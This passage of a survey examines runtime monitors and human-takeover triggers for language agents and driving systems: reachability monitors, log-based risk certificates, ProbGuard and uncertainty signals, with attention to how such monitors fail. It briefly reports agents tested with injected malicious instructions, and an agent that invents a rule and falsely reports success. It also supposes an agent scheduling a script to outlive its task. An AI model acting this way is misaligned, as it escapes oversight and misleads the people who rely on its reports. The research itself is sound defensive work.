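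The driving test is more informative. A car moved at a constant 10 m/s past two obstacles, and every half second the system used a text description to choose whether to go left, straight or right. Each system in the table steered for the entire drive.

| Who steered | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that knew the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained on correct answers | 81.9% | 16.2% |
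| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Working from text made ReGuard about eight percentage points worse than a policy that received the car's position and heading as numbers. ReGuard also took 66 hours to train on a graphics card, compared with one hour for the other policy. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o provides little evidence about newer models or models given time to reason.

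### Why a one-step monitor fires too late

A simpler monitor would only check whether the next action causes a crash. In the driving test, such a monitor can give no warning even after a crash has become unavoidable.

Suppose a circular obstacle with a radius of 10 metres lies straight ahead. The car's turning radius is 12 metres, so it has to start turning at least 18.4 metres from the obstacle's centre (√(2 × 12 × 10 + 10²)), or 8.4 metres from its edge. The car travels 5 metres between decisions, so a monitor that looks only one step ahead detects nothing until the edge is 5 metres away, when steering can no longer prevent a collision.

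Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor of this kind, modelled on the safety classifier Llama Guard, and used it to supervise three Llama models of different sizes. On its own, the monitor had the lowest failure rate of the guardrails they compared, but only because the simulation ended whenever it fired, as if a moving car could stop instantly. The cars reached the goal no more often with the monitor than without it.

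They then gave the monitor a fallback, the language model trained on correct answers. That model had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it was always in control, but it barely improved the success rate as a fallback. ReGuard did better with all three models because it learned the monitor and the fallback together, so it intervened while the fallback could still help.

This result shows that even a competent rescuer is of little use if the trigger fires too late. With a human rescuer, the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds adds another 27.2 metres at 10 m/s, so the request would have to come about 36 metres before the edge of the obstacle.

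Software agents often have an advantage here because many can pause. A shopping website will usually wait while the user reads a message, so seconds matter less. But the user can't recover actions the agent has already used up. If the agent in the example asks for help after removing the $5 item, the user has one removal left and a cart that no single removal can fix. For such an agent, the time budget is partly a number of remaining steps, and the trigger has to fire while a safe sequence of steps still exists.

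### A monitor that overrates its own fallback

ReGuard's monitor also caught only 56% of unsafe actions, though it correctly passed 99% of safe ones. An action counted as unsafe if the car went on to fail even though ReGuard's fallback took over after it.

The monitor was almost perfect when judged by what the best driver could still recover from, wrongly rejecting only 1% of recoverable actions, but it missed nearly half of the dangers when judged by what ReGuard could recover from. Pandya and colleagues explain that the learned value was close to that of the policy with access to the true state, but overestimated how well ReGuard's own fallback could recover.

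The same error would be worse with a human as the fallback. A value function trained on the assumption that an expert will steer would trigger a takeover request at the last point from which an expert could recover, and most people would then crash. The first stage of the two-stage handover rule addresses this by computing the value for the person who will take over. For a learned monitor, that means training on simulations in which a realistic model of that person takes control. A designer could also raise the threshold above zero, though this would cause more false alarms.

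False alarms can make a monitor useless too. When Pandya and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the actions with minimal reasoning, it recognised 92% of the unsafe ones but also rejected 98% of the safe ones.

### Advising a simulated driver

In a third experiment, the language model could only give advice, and a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the driver. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so the experiment tested whether it could word its advice persuasively. One version of the driver had no particular personality, and the other did the opposite of what it was told unless the advice sounded urgent.

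When ReGuard gave advice at every step, the ordinary driver reached the goal in 84.9% of runs, compared with 82.4% when the untrained model gave the advice. The driver who responded only to urgency reached it in 53.3% of runs with ReGuard and 42.9% with the untrained model. ReGuard had learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters.

When the adviser intervened only if the driver's intended action looked unsafe, the ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9% without advice to 64.2%, and the other driver's rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. But it gave advice in 62% of steps for the ordinary driver and 72% for the other. A real driver would probably stop listening even if the advice were much less frequent, and a simulated driver that answers at once can't be used to measure takeover time. The experiment does suggest that the wording of a takeover request should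 be tested as much as its timing.

### Predicting consequences without training

A designer without a simulator can ask a language model to predict the outcome of each action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this on office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks. In the strictest version, a gate blocked any action with a predicted violation and made the agent revise it. The table compares each agent without predictions to the same agent with the gate.

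| Agent | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Safe successes, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four agents safer on the digital tasks, but only one of them safer on the household tasks. With the gate, agents used 6.3 times as many tokens on the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Showing agents the prediction without enforcing it was less effective, and it lowered the safety scores of two of the four agents on the digital tasks.

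Zhao and colleagues found that safety gains could persist even when they deliberately corrupted the predictions, so some of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider rather than from better foresight. The predictions also became less reliable further into the future, where a takeover trigger most depends on them. Because most actions are harmless, a predictor could be accurate overall while missing many of the risky ones.

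This is evidence against relying on a language model's untrained forecasts, but only weak evidence against ReGuard, which learned its values from outcomes in a simulator.

### A backward reachable tube for text

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability to a language model's text generation. As the model writes, it computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, for each token. Karnik and Bansal used the hidden state at the model's 20th layer as the state of the system and assumed that the model always picks its most likely next token. This makes the dynamics deterministic, so the same hidden state always leads to the same continuation. Most deployed models choose tokens partly at random, which the method does not account for.

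The failure set came from a classifier for offensive language, which its developers had trained on about 58 million tweets. If *c* is the probability that the text so far is offensive, the margin is ℓ = 0.5 − *c*, and the value is the smallest margin from now to the end of the response:

V(z_t) = min ℓ(z_τ), for τ from t to T

This formula has no maximum over control inputs, so a negative value means that the text will become offensive if nobody intervenes, whereas in ordinary reachability it means that failure is unavoidable. The formula resembles the second stage of the handover rule, which also follows the automation's behaviour during the wait.

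Karnik and Bansal trained two versions of the monitor. One learns the minimum margin described above, which corresponds to the backward reachable tube, and the other learns only whether the finished response is offensive. Suppose a response contains an insult followed by an apology, so the margin falls from 0.4 to −0.3 and then rises to 0.2. The tube version should give the response a value of −0.3 from the start and raise an alarm, while the other version should give it 0.2 and let it pass.

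They tested both on five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, from Qwen2-1.5B to gpt-oss-20b. The two baselines were SAP, which encloses safe hidden states in a many-sided region, and RE-Control, which learns a value function for steering the model. The results for Llama2-7b were:

| Monitor | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | 100% | 99.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 0% |
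| Tube version | 98.5% | 25% |
| Final-outcome version | 96% | 16% |

The baselines were useless as monitors, since one flagged almost everything and the other nothing. The tube version was much better but still raised many false alarms. About 14% of this model's responses to one set of test prompts were offensive. At that rate, roughly 39% of the tube version's alarms would be real, compared with about half for the other version. Some of the false alarms may be artefacts of the scoring, which is based only on the finished response and so counts an insult followed by an apology as safe.

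On average, the tube version raised the alarm 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text. At 50 tokens a second, ten tokens take a fifth of a second, which is too short for a person to react. But a model can stop generating text and withhold what it has produced until somebody has read it, so even a short warning is enough to prevent publication. Karnik and Bansal mention human review as one possible response to an alarm, though their experiments test only detection and automatic steering.

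When the value is too low, the system steers by trying small random changes to the hidden state and keeping the one that gives the highest value. Among prompts that otherwise led to offensive responses, the tube version made 54% to 85% of the responses inoffensive, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 40% for SAP and 17% to 48% for RE-Control.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the same classifier defined failure, trained the value function and scored the results. Steering also made some responses less coherent. In one example, it turned a description of sexual violence into a question about being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The classifier is unlikely to flag nonsense or politely worded dangerous advice. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their experiments leave out other harms, such as misinformation and encouragement of self-harm.

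*AERIC* (2026) targets harm that is implicit in a conversation. It also estimates future hazard from hidden states, using only those the model has already computed, so it doesn't need to run the model a second time.

### Where reliable outcomes come from

The experiments support judging a language agent's actions by what can still happen afterwards, which is one part of reachability analysis, but they don't provide the formal guarantee that normally comes with it. Pandya and colleagues point out that statistical methods such as conformal prediction can add one after training. As with other learned value functions, that guarantee would cover only situations like those in the simulator. Cao and Bansal's experiment with black ice shows how a learned monitor can fail when the world changes but still looks familiar. A shopping agent's monitor could fail in the same way if a website changed its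 refund policy but not its layout.

Training also depends on a simulator that gives accurate feedback on outcomes. In the driving test, the same training method produced a success rate of 81.9% when feedback was based on the correct answers and 44.4% when it was based on another language model's judgments. Pandya and colleagues call the lack of such simulators an open challenge for many kinds of agent. They also had to define failure before training, so a user with different limits might need a newly trained guardrail.

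Conversations are especially hard to simulate. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a support agent that tells a user to get some rest after the user hints at suicidal thoughts. The reply would pass a check on tone, but it may leave the user in greater danger. They propose simulating the next few turns before the agent replies, which would extend a framework they have used for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. The simulation would need a realistic model of a distressed person, and researchers can't obtain one by letting an agent fail with real users thousands of times.

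Digital tasks are easier, because a sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer system) can record whether an agent deleted a file or sent an email. Somebody still has to define which outcomes count as failures, because the record doesn't show whether the user would have wanted the action.

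## Can the risk of a tool-using agent be bounded in advance?

Engineers who deploy a language agent can rarely simulate everything it might encounter, but they usually have logs of what it has done. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses such logs to compute an upper limit on the probability that an agent does irreversible harm during a task. The limit holds for any agent that runs behind the accompanying safety filter, so a company can switch to a newer language model without recomputing it. ReGuard, by contrast, learned its safety values in a simulator and has no formal guarantee.

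One of the actions in their model, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the task, so the filter is also a takeover trigger.

### From transcripts to a few facts

The full state of a language agent is its whole transcript, and an agent hardly ever produces the same transcript twice. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a short list of true-or-false facts that an engineer chooses for the application, a step known as predicate abstraction. Their file-system example uses four facts:

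- The agent is in a protected directory.
- It has permission to write.
- It has confirmation for the change.
- It has already issued a destructive call.

Four true-or-false facts give 16 possible states. The agent has six actions: read, chmod (which changes permissions), write, delete, send and HALT. This makes 96 state-action pairs, and each pair is a row in a table that gives the probability of every possible next state. The failure set contains the states in which an irreversible call has done harm. The model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

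The probabilities come from counting outcomes in the logs. But if an agent stops using a call after a bad result, the number of times the call appears in the log depends on its outcomes, so the usual error limits for a fixed number of samples no longer apply. Baheri and Wei therefore fix the number of samples per row before anyone looks at the log. They use that many samples, starting from the first, and discard the rest. They treat a row with too few samples as completely unknown.

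### One row worked through

Take a single action in a single state, with two possible outcomes, harm and no harm. Suppose the log contains 4,000 uses of it, 1% of which ended in harm. The true probability could be higher, so the method surrounds the estimate with a confidence set, which contains all probabilities within a radius β of the estimate:

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here *n* is the number of samples, *k* the number of possible outcomes and *R* the number of rows. The accepted error δ is the chance that at least one row's confidence set misses the true probabilities. With 4,000 samples, two outcomes, 20 rows and δ = 5%, the logarithm is ln(800) ≈ 6.68, and β = √(0.0005 × 6.68) ≈ 0.058.

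The radius limits the sum of the changes across all outcomes. Moving 2.9 percentage points from "no harm" to "harm" changes each probability by 2.9 points, which uses up the whole radius. The highest probability of harm consistent with the data is therefore 3.9%.

| What the log contains | Probability used | Harm per call | Harm within ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% harm | The estimate | 1% | 9.6% |
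| 1% harm | The worst in the confidence set | 3.9% | 33% |
| No harm at all | The worst in the confidence set | 2.9% | 25% |

If the engineer accepts a 10% risk per task, they could allow ten such calls based on the estimate, but not based on the worst case. In the last row, 4,000 uses without an accident still leave a possible risk of 25% over ten calls. Getting that risk below 5% would take about 128,000 accident-free uses, so an action that can do harm directly will rarely pass.

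### The worst agent and the worst probabilities

Value iteration combines the rows into a risk for the whole task. Like Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, it works backwards from the end. Let V_k(s) be the worst-case probability of harm from state *s* with *k* calls left. It is 1 in the failure set and 0 after HALT, and V₀ is 0 in every other state. For each further call,

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions, max over the confidence set, of Σ q(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′)

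where q(s′) is the probability of moving to the next state s′. High values are bad here, whereas low values of the safety value function are bad.

In the braking car's game, the controller tries to avoid failure and only the disturbance opposes it. This formula treats the agent as an opponent too, by assuming it always picks the most dangerous action the filter permits. The result therefore holds for every agent, however badly its model behaves.

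The same formula covers actions that never appear in the logs. Suppose no log contains a delete in some state, and the engineer has listed harm as a possible outcome. With no data on that action, the probability of harm could be as high as 100%, so the filter must forbid the delete or keep the agent from reaching that state. If every listed outcome is harmless and leads nowhere dangerous, the filter can permit the action without any data.

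A call can also be dangerous because it makes a later harmful call possible. In the file-system example, changing permissions in production before getting confirmation does no harm in itself, but it makes a harmful write possible. The filter that Baheri and Wei tested blocks the permission change, one call before the harm would occur.

A filter that permits only HALT has zero risk but is useless. To find a better one, the algorithm starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the risk is within the budget. It gives priority to removals that lower the risk a lot and barely affect a typical run of the task.

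### How close the limit is to the true risk

Checking the limit requires an environment with known probabilities. Baheri and Wei used a 7 × 7 grid in which the agent has 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite corner. The nine cells in the middle are the failure set, and each move has a 16% chance of going astray. Without a filter, the worst possible agent ends up in the failure set almost every time.

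They generated 100 separate sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a filter with a 10% risk budget from each set.

| Logged episodes | Sets in which the limit held | Average limit | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The true risk never exceeded the limit, but the limit was 9 to 38 times as high. More data made the filters slightly riskier, because smaller confidence sets let them permit more actions within the budget. For one fixed filter with a true risk of 0.9%, the limit fell from 18.9% with 3,000 episodes to 2.3% with 120,000.

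This caution restricts the agent, as that filter forbade 50.5% of the state-action pairs. Using all the samples instead of a fixed number per row would have cut this share to 25.5%, but the guarantee would no longer have applied.

### Five filters and seven agents

Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes in the file system, in which a scripted agent gets confirmation and then makes an authorised change. The agent never takes either of the two routes to harm, so neither appears in the logs. Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs and tested each with the scripted agent and with an adversarial agent that tries to do harm.

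| Filter | Pairs forbidden | Computed risk | Harm by the adversarial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case in the confidence sets | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian estimate with a 95% margin | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Forbid anything logged fewer than 10 times | 80.2% | None given | 0% |
| Trust the estimated probabilities | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Check only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | 0% (that agent only) | 100% |

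The last two filters rely on logs without accidents and give no protection against an agent that behaves differently. The simple count threshold is safe but forbids 77 of the 96 pairs, while the worst-case filter forbids four. The scripted agent succeeded in 99% of episodes with every filter because it never needs the forbidden actions, so this test doesn't show how much the extra restrictions would hinder an agent that acts differently.

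A computed risk of zero also suggests that the listed outcomes leave practically no route to harm once those four pairs are forbidden. If so, the result depends much more on the engineer's list of outcomes than on the estimated probabilities.

Baheri and Wei then tested the worst-case filter on seven agents without refitting it. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small Qwen2.5 models, each run at two randomness settings. Some episodes included malicious instructions in the material the agent read. When the filter blocked a call, the model could propose another, and a fourth refusal in a row triggered HALT. The table shows four of the seven agents.

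| Agent | Harm, without → with filter | Success, without → with filter | Blocked proposals per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% → 0% | 99.3% → 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% → 0% | 3.3% → 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% → 0% | 55.3% → 55.3% | 6.5 |

None of the seven models caused harm in a total of 1,050 episodes, which is compatible with an average harm rate of up to 0.29%. The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded more often with the filter. It tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, and when the filter blocked that call, it went back for it.

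The smallest model always started with the forbidden permission change, never finished the task and ended every episode with HALT. A human backup would have received all 150 of its tasks. The method limits missed dangers but not the number of handovers, whereas a conformal threshold set on successful runs does the reverse.

### Whether the facts capture what matters

The guarantee assumes that nothing in the transcript affects what happens next except the chosen facts and the current action. Suppose an agent gets permission to email the canteen menu but emails the payroll instead. If the only relevant fact the engineer chose is "has confirmation", the filter lets the payroll through. To block it, the engineer would have needed a fact that ties the confirmation to a particular file.

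Baheri and Wei test for missing facts by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous state once the current state and action are known. They found no dependence in 160 rows of the grid or 15 rows of the file system. When they deleted the confirmation fact, the test detected a dependence in 4 of 7 rows. The test can expose a missing fact, but passing it doesn't prove that the list of facts is complete. It also covers only rows with enough data, and dangerous rows tend to have the least data.

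They also prove a version of the guarantee for facts that capture almost everything. If the hidden history can shift the next-state probabilities by at most η, measured in the same way as the radius, the limit rises by at most *T*·η/2 over *T* calls. Over ten calls, a tolerance of 0.01 would raise the limit by at most 5 percentage points. However, a tolerance that small can't be confirmed from the file-system logs, because randomly shuffled data produced apparent shifts as large as 0.20. A tolerance of 0.20 could raise the limit by as much as 100 points over the same ten calls.

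The environment must also respond the same way to every agent, as a file system does but people don't. In the simulation, each read has a 50% chance of obtaining confirmation, whichever agent performs it. With real users, a more persuasive model might get confirmation far more often than the model that produced the logs.

Finally, the method assumes the facts it is given are correct. A program can look up whether an agent has write permission, but other facts require judgment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) contrasts a daily limit on payments, which a program can check exactly, with a ban on emailing personal data, which depends on a fallible classifier. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a filter that applies fixed rules to tool calls but uses a language model to turn free-text tool outputs into the events those rules refer to. If the language model misreads an output, the rules produce the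 wrong result.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, keep the classifier's uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose an agent may not send data outside the company if either of two messages is confidential, and a classifier puts the probabilities at 45% and 25%. With a cut-off of 50%, both messages are treated as not confidential. But the probability that at least one is confidential could be anywhere from 45% to 70%, depending on how the two are related. Their method computes an upper limit on this probability that holds however the messages are related. The exact calculation grows exponentially, so they use a faster approximation that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it.

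An agent could also construct the facts itself. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) takes this approach because language environments don't come with a list of states, and the approach improved performance on five benchmarks. But a guarantee meant for every agent can't depend on facts each agent defines for itself.

### Whether the list of outcomes is complete

The logs supply the probabilities, but the engineer has to list the possible outcomes of each call. Including extra outcomes only loosens the limit on risk, while omitting one can invalidate it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt and Galesloot, 2026) also assumes that the possible outcomes are known. Its filter learns the probabilities as the agent acts, but has to be given the possible transitions from the start.

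*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) shows how hard it is to get such a list right. It sorts 536 tools for AI agents into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. AI helped draft the classification, and Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of the 148 ratings from this review, 75 matched the draft, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class and 6 put it in a more reversible one. Most of these ratings were AI proposals that Sufi approved, so the mismatches don't give an error rate. Some mismatches came from different definitions, such as whether to count the people who may see a change before somebody reverses it. The review also contained plain mistakes. For example, one AI proposal put a browser tool in the safest class because it didn't account for an option that writes the output to a file.

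Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a system that stores versions of code, did not fully restore the earlier state when a merge was in progress. Restoring a saved copy of a file can erase a colleague's later edits. An engineer who defines failure as irreversible harm needs facts that record such circumstances.

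Irreversibility alone is also a poor definition of harm. Sending a routine email is irreversible but usually harmless, while a reversible action can do serious damage before anyone reverses it. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of the 536 tools in the least reversible class. A filter that treated every use of those tools as a failure would constantly hand control to a human, so somebody has to decide which uses are harmful.

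A complete list is harder to write for more capable agents, because they are more likely to find routes that nobody thought of. For example, an agent might write a script that a scheduled job runs after the task has ended. Testing three small models that choose from six actions provides little evidence about this problem.

### Whether stopping is safe

Baheri and Wei assume that HALT is safe from every state outside the failure set. This is reasonable for an agent that edits files, since the edits can be finished later, but less reasonable for one that has moved half the records from one database to another or taken a server offline that other people need.

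The model also ends at the handover, so it leaves out any mistakes the human then makes. In terms of the two-stage handover rule, it assumes that the human can recover from every state outside the failure set. Ray similarly treats escalation to the human as an oracle that always decides correctly.

A designer could replace the zero risk assigned after HALT with an estimate of how often people mishandle a handover from each state. The rest of the calculation would stay the same, but the filter could no longer guarantee an arbitrarily low risk, because HALT is always permitted and the calculation uses the worst permitted action. If people mishandled 2% of handovers at the start of a task, no filter could bring the computed risk below 2%.

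Letting the agent try again before HALT can prevent handovers, as it did for the 3-billion-parameter model, but agents don't always recover from a refusal. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on simulated airline and retail customer service, with a verifier to block tool calls that broke the rules. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of these calls, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. They completed at most 21% of the tasks in which a call was blocked.

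When an agent used up its three attempts, this system accepted the last proposal, whereas Baheri and Wei's filter hands the task to a person, so the harm figures are not comparable. But with recovery rates this low, a filter that ends in HALT would pass most blocked tasks to a person.

### How the table grows

Each added fact doubles the number of possible states. The table below assumes five actions that need data (HALT needs none) and 4,000 samples per row.

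| Facts | States | Rows to learn | Logged calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 320,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 20 million |
| 20 | 1 million | 5.2 million | 21 billion |

These are minimum figures, because they assume that the logs cover all rows evenly. The radius grows slowly with the number of rows, rising from 0.058 to 0.098 in the worked example when the rows increase from 20 to 5.2 million. The number of possible outcomes matters more. With ten facts and no restriction on which of the 1,024 states can follow a call, the radius is 0.60, and an outcome that never appears in the log could have a probability of 30%. The engineer therefore has to keep the lists of outcomes short as well as complete.

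Many combinations of facts never occur in practice, and the filter keeps the agent out of others. When a row has too little data, the filter blocks anything that might lead to harm, so using too many facts causes false alarms. Using too few is more dangerous because it can hide a risk without any sign in the result.

The bound also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. At the worked example's 3.9% risk per call, the worst-case risk reaches 98% after 100 calls, while the file-system episodes ended after ten calls. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of language agents. The review found that runtime monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches, and that existing methods can't handle plans of 50 to 500 or more actions.

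### Other probabilistic models of agents

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a system with known transition probabilities will reach a bad state, using software such as PRISM or Storm. Most applications to language agents analyse one particular agent. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) builds the part of the environment that a given model can reach by prompting the model for an action in each state, then uses Storm to compute an exact answer. The method requires a known environment and a model whose action depends only on the current state, and each new model requires a new analysis.

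*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) automatically groups the steps in an agent's recorded runs into states, estimates how often each state follows another, and tests whether the current state is enough to predict the next. On seven simulated agent systems, its predictions of the share of runs that would have succeeded after a given number of steps were within 5.3 percentage points of the results on held-out data. The method measures how reliable an agent is when it behaves normally, so it gives no protection against an agent that behaves differently.

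*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses this kind of model to trigger an intervention. It also reduces the state to true-or-false facts, learns transition probabilities from 30 runs and uses PRISM to compute the probability that the current run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and Wei tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

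| Response | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest stop setting, about 87% of tasks were neither completed nor unsafe. If every stop were a handover, a person would do most of the work. Warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness, but 14% of the tasks were still unsafe.

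Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on a conventional self-driving system in a simulator. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios. Four of the warnings came more than six seconds ahead, but the other three came less than a second ahead, too late for an average driver to take over. Raising the threshold to 50% made some warnings come earlier but increased the false-alarm rate to 75%, and at 70% every safe run set off an alarm.

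ProbGuard treats its estimated probabilities as exact. Wang and Wei themselves calculate that a formal guarantee for the household agent would take between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the task, instead of 30. The learned model also combines the agent's choices with the environment's responses, so replacing the agent requires collecting new runs.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents the method closest to Baheri and Wei's. The method also assumes the worst probabilities that the samples allow and covers every agent behind the filter. In the paper's experiments, filters that treated estimated probabilities as exact could exceed the permitted risk. The method's filter is more flexible than a fixed list of forbidden actions because it tracks how much risk remains. An agent with a risk budget of 5% can take an action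 with a 3% risk of immediate harm and, if no harm occurs, continue with a budget of about 2.1%. However, the data collection is stricter. According to Baheri and Wei, the method draws a set number of samples for each state and action from a simulator, whereas their own method can use logs of ordinary work.

Baheri and Wei also list an alternative confidence set for this method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact when there are two outcomes. For the action with 4,000 uses and no accidents, a one-sided version gives a worst-case risk of about 0.15% per call instead of 2.9%, and 1.5% over ten calls instead of 25%. The worked example is therefore cautious largely because its formula uses the same margin of error around an estimate of 0% as around one of 50%.

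## Do language agents know when to ask for help?

Baheri and Wei's filter needs logs and a list of everything each call might do. A trigger based on the language model's own uncertainty needs neither, which makes it attractive for agents that work in environments nobody has modelled. But it works only if the model's uncertainty is high when it is about to make a mistake.

### Four signals of uncertainty

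The signal that takes the least computation is the probability a language model assigns to each token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole command, but longer commands then score lower. At 95% per token, a ten-token command scores 60% and a forty-token command 13%. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) therefore also uses the geometric mean, which is 95% for both. Wording affects the probability too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them.

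Sampling gets around the wording problem. The agent generates its next action several times, and software groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out the old reports, and ten samples of its next action fall into three groups:

| Meaning of the action | Samples | Share *p* | −p·log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move last year's reports to the archive | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
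| Delete last year's reports | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Delete all reports | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The last column adds up to an entropy of 1.30 bits. If the threshold is 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two actions, the agent asks the user what to do. For a clearer request, nine samples might list the folder's contents and one open a file. That gives 0.47 bits, so the agent goes ahead. Without the grouping, ten differently worded commands would give 3.32 bits even if they all did the same thing.

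Grouping actions is harder than grouping answers because, as Lin and colleagues note, whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. For example, the commands for moving a file to the archive and moving it to the bin are almost the same, but their consequences differ.

Engineers can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed, which takes one extra call. Or they can train the model to decide for itself when to ask for help, by rewarding useful questions and penalising needless ones.

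### Declining a factual question

The simplest way for a model to signal that it needs help is to decline to answer a question. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, asks factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which the model guessed rather than declined, among those it did not answer correctly. In the firm's tests of October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Since all four are leading models, the tendency to guess doesn't depend on capability alone.

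The rate does not measure how often a model is wrong overall. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest gives six wrong answers, as does one that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 10% of the rest.

A factual test measures whether a model recognises gaps in what it has memorised, which an agent can often fill by looking things up. It doesn't measure whether the agent would notice that a request has two meanings, that a file has changed since it last looked, or that it lacks permission. The test questions are also independent, so skipping one doesn't affect the others, whereas an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave things in a bad state.

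### Why a task of many steps is harder

If any error makes the whole task fail and errors are independent, an agent that gets 98% of its steps right completes 67% of 20-step tasks and 36% of 50-step tasks. But errors are rarely independent, because each step builds on earlier ones. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50% if both succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. An agent can therefore be perfectly calibrated at every step and still misjudge its chance of completing the task.

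The study also tested two small models on simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The simulator's built-in planner showed when a step had set the agent back. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51% of runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First error, as a share of the run | 35% | 20% |
| Stated confidence in that step | 86% | 84% |
| Runs with an error that still succeeded | 10% | 8% |
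| Predicted minus actual success, steps 1–10 | −12 points | +30 points |
| Predicted minus actual success, steps 41–50 | +42 points | +83 points |

In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been, but it usually had too few steps left to finish. The agents were overconfident late in a run partly because successful runs end early. Most runs still going at step 41 are failing, and the agents' predictions didn't reflect this.

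The number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The step count scored 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, while stated confidence scored 0.53 and 0.29. Llama tended to be more confident when it was failing. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also overconfident at every step of a short question-answering task, but its confidence was more informative than the step count on that task.

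An agent can also be confidently wrong about the world. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in a business-management system, where it invented a rule that damaged LED boards must be stored in the fridge. The system rejected malformed commands but not bad decisions, so the code ran, and the agent almost always reported success whether or not the result was right. If all ten samples from such an agent chose the fridge, their entropy would be zero, and a trigger based on entropy would not call for human help.

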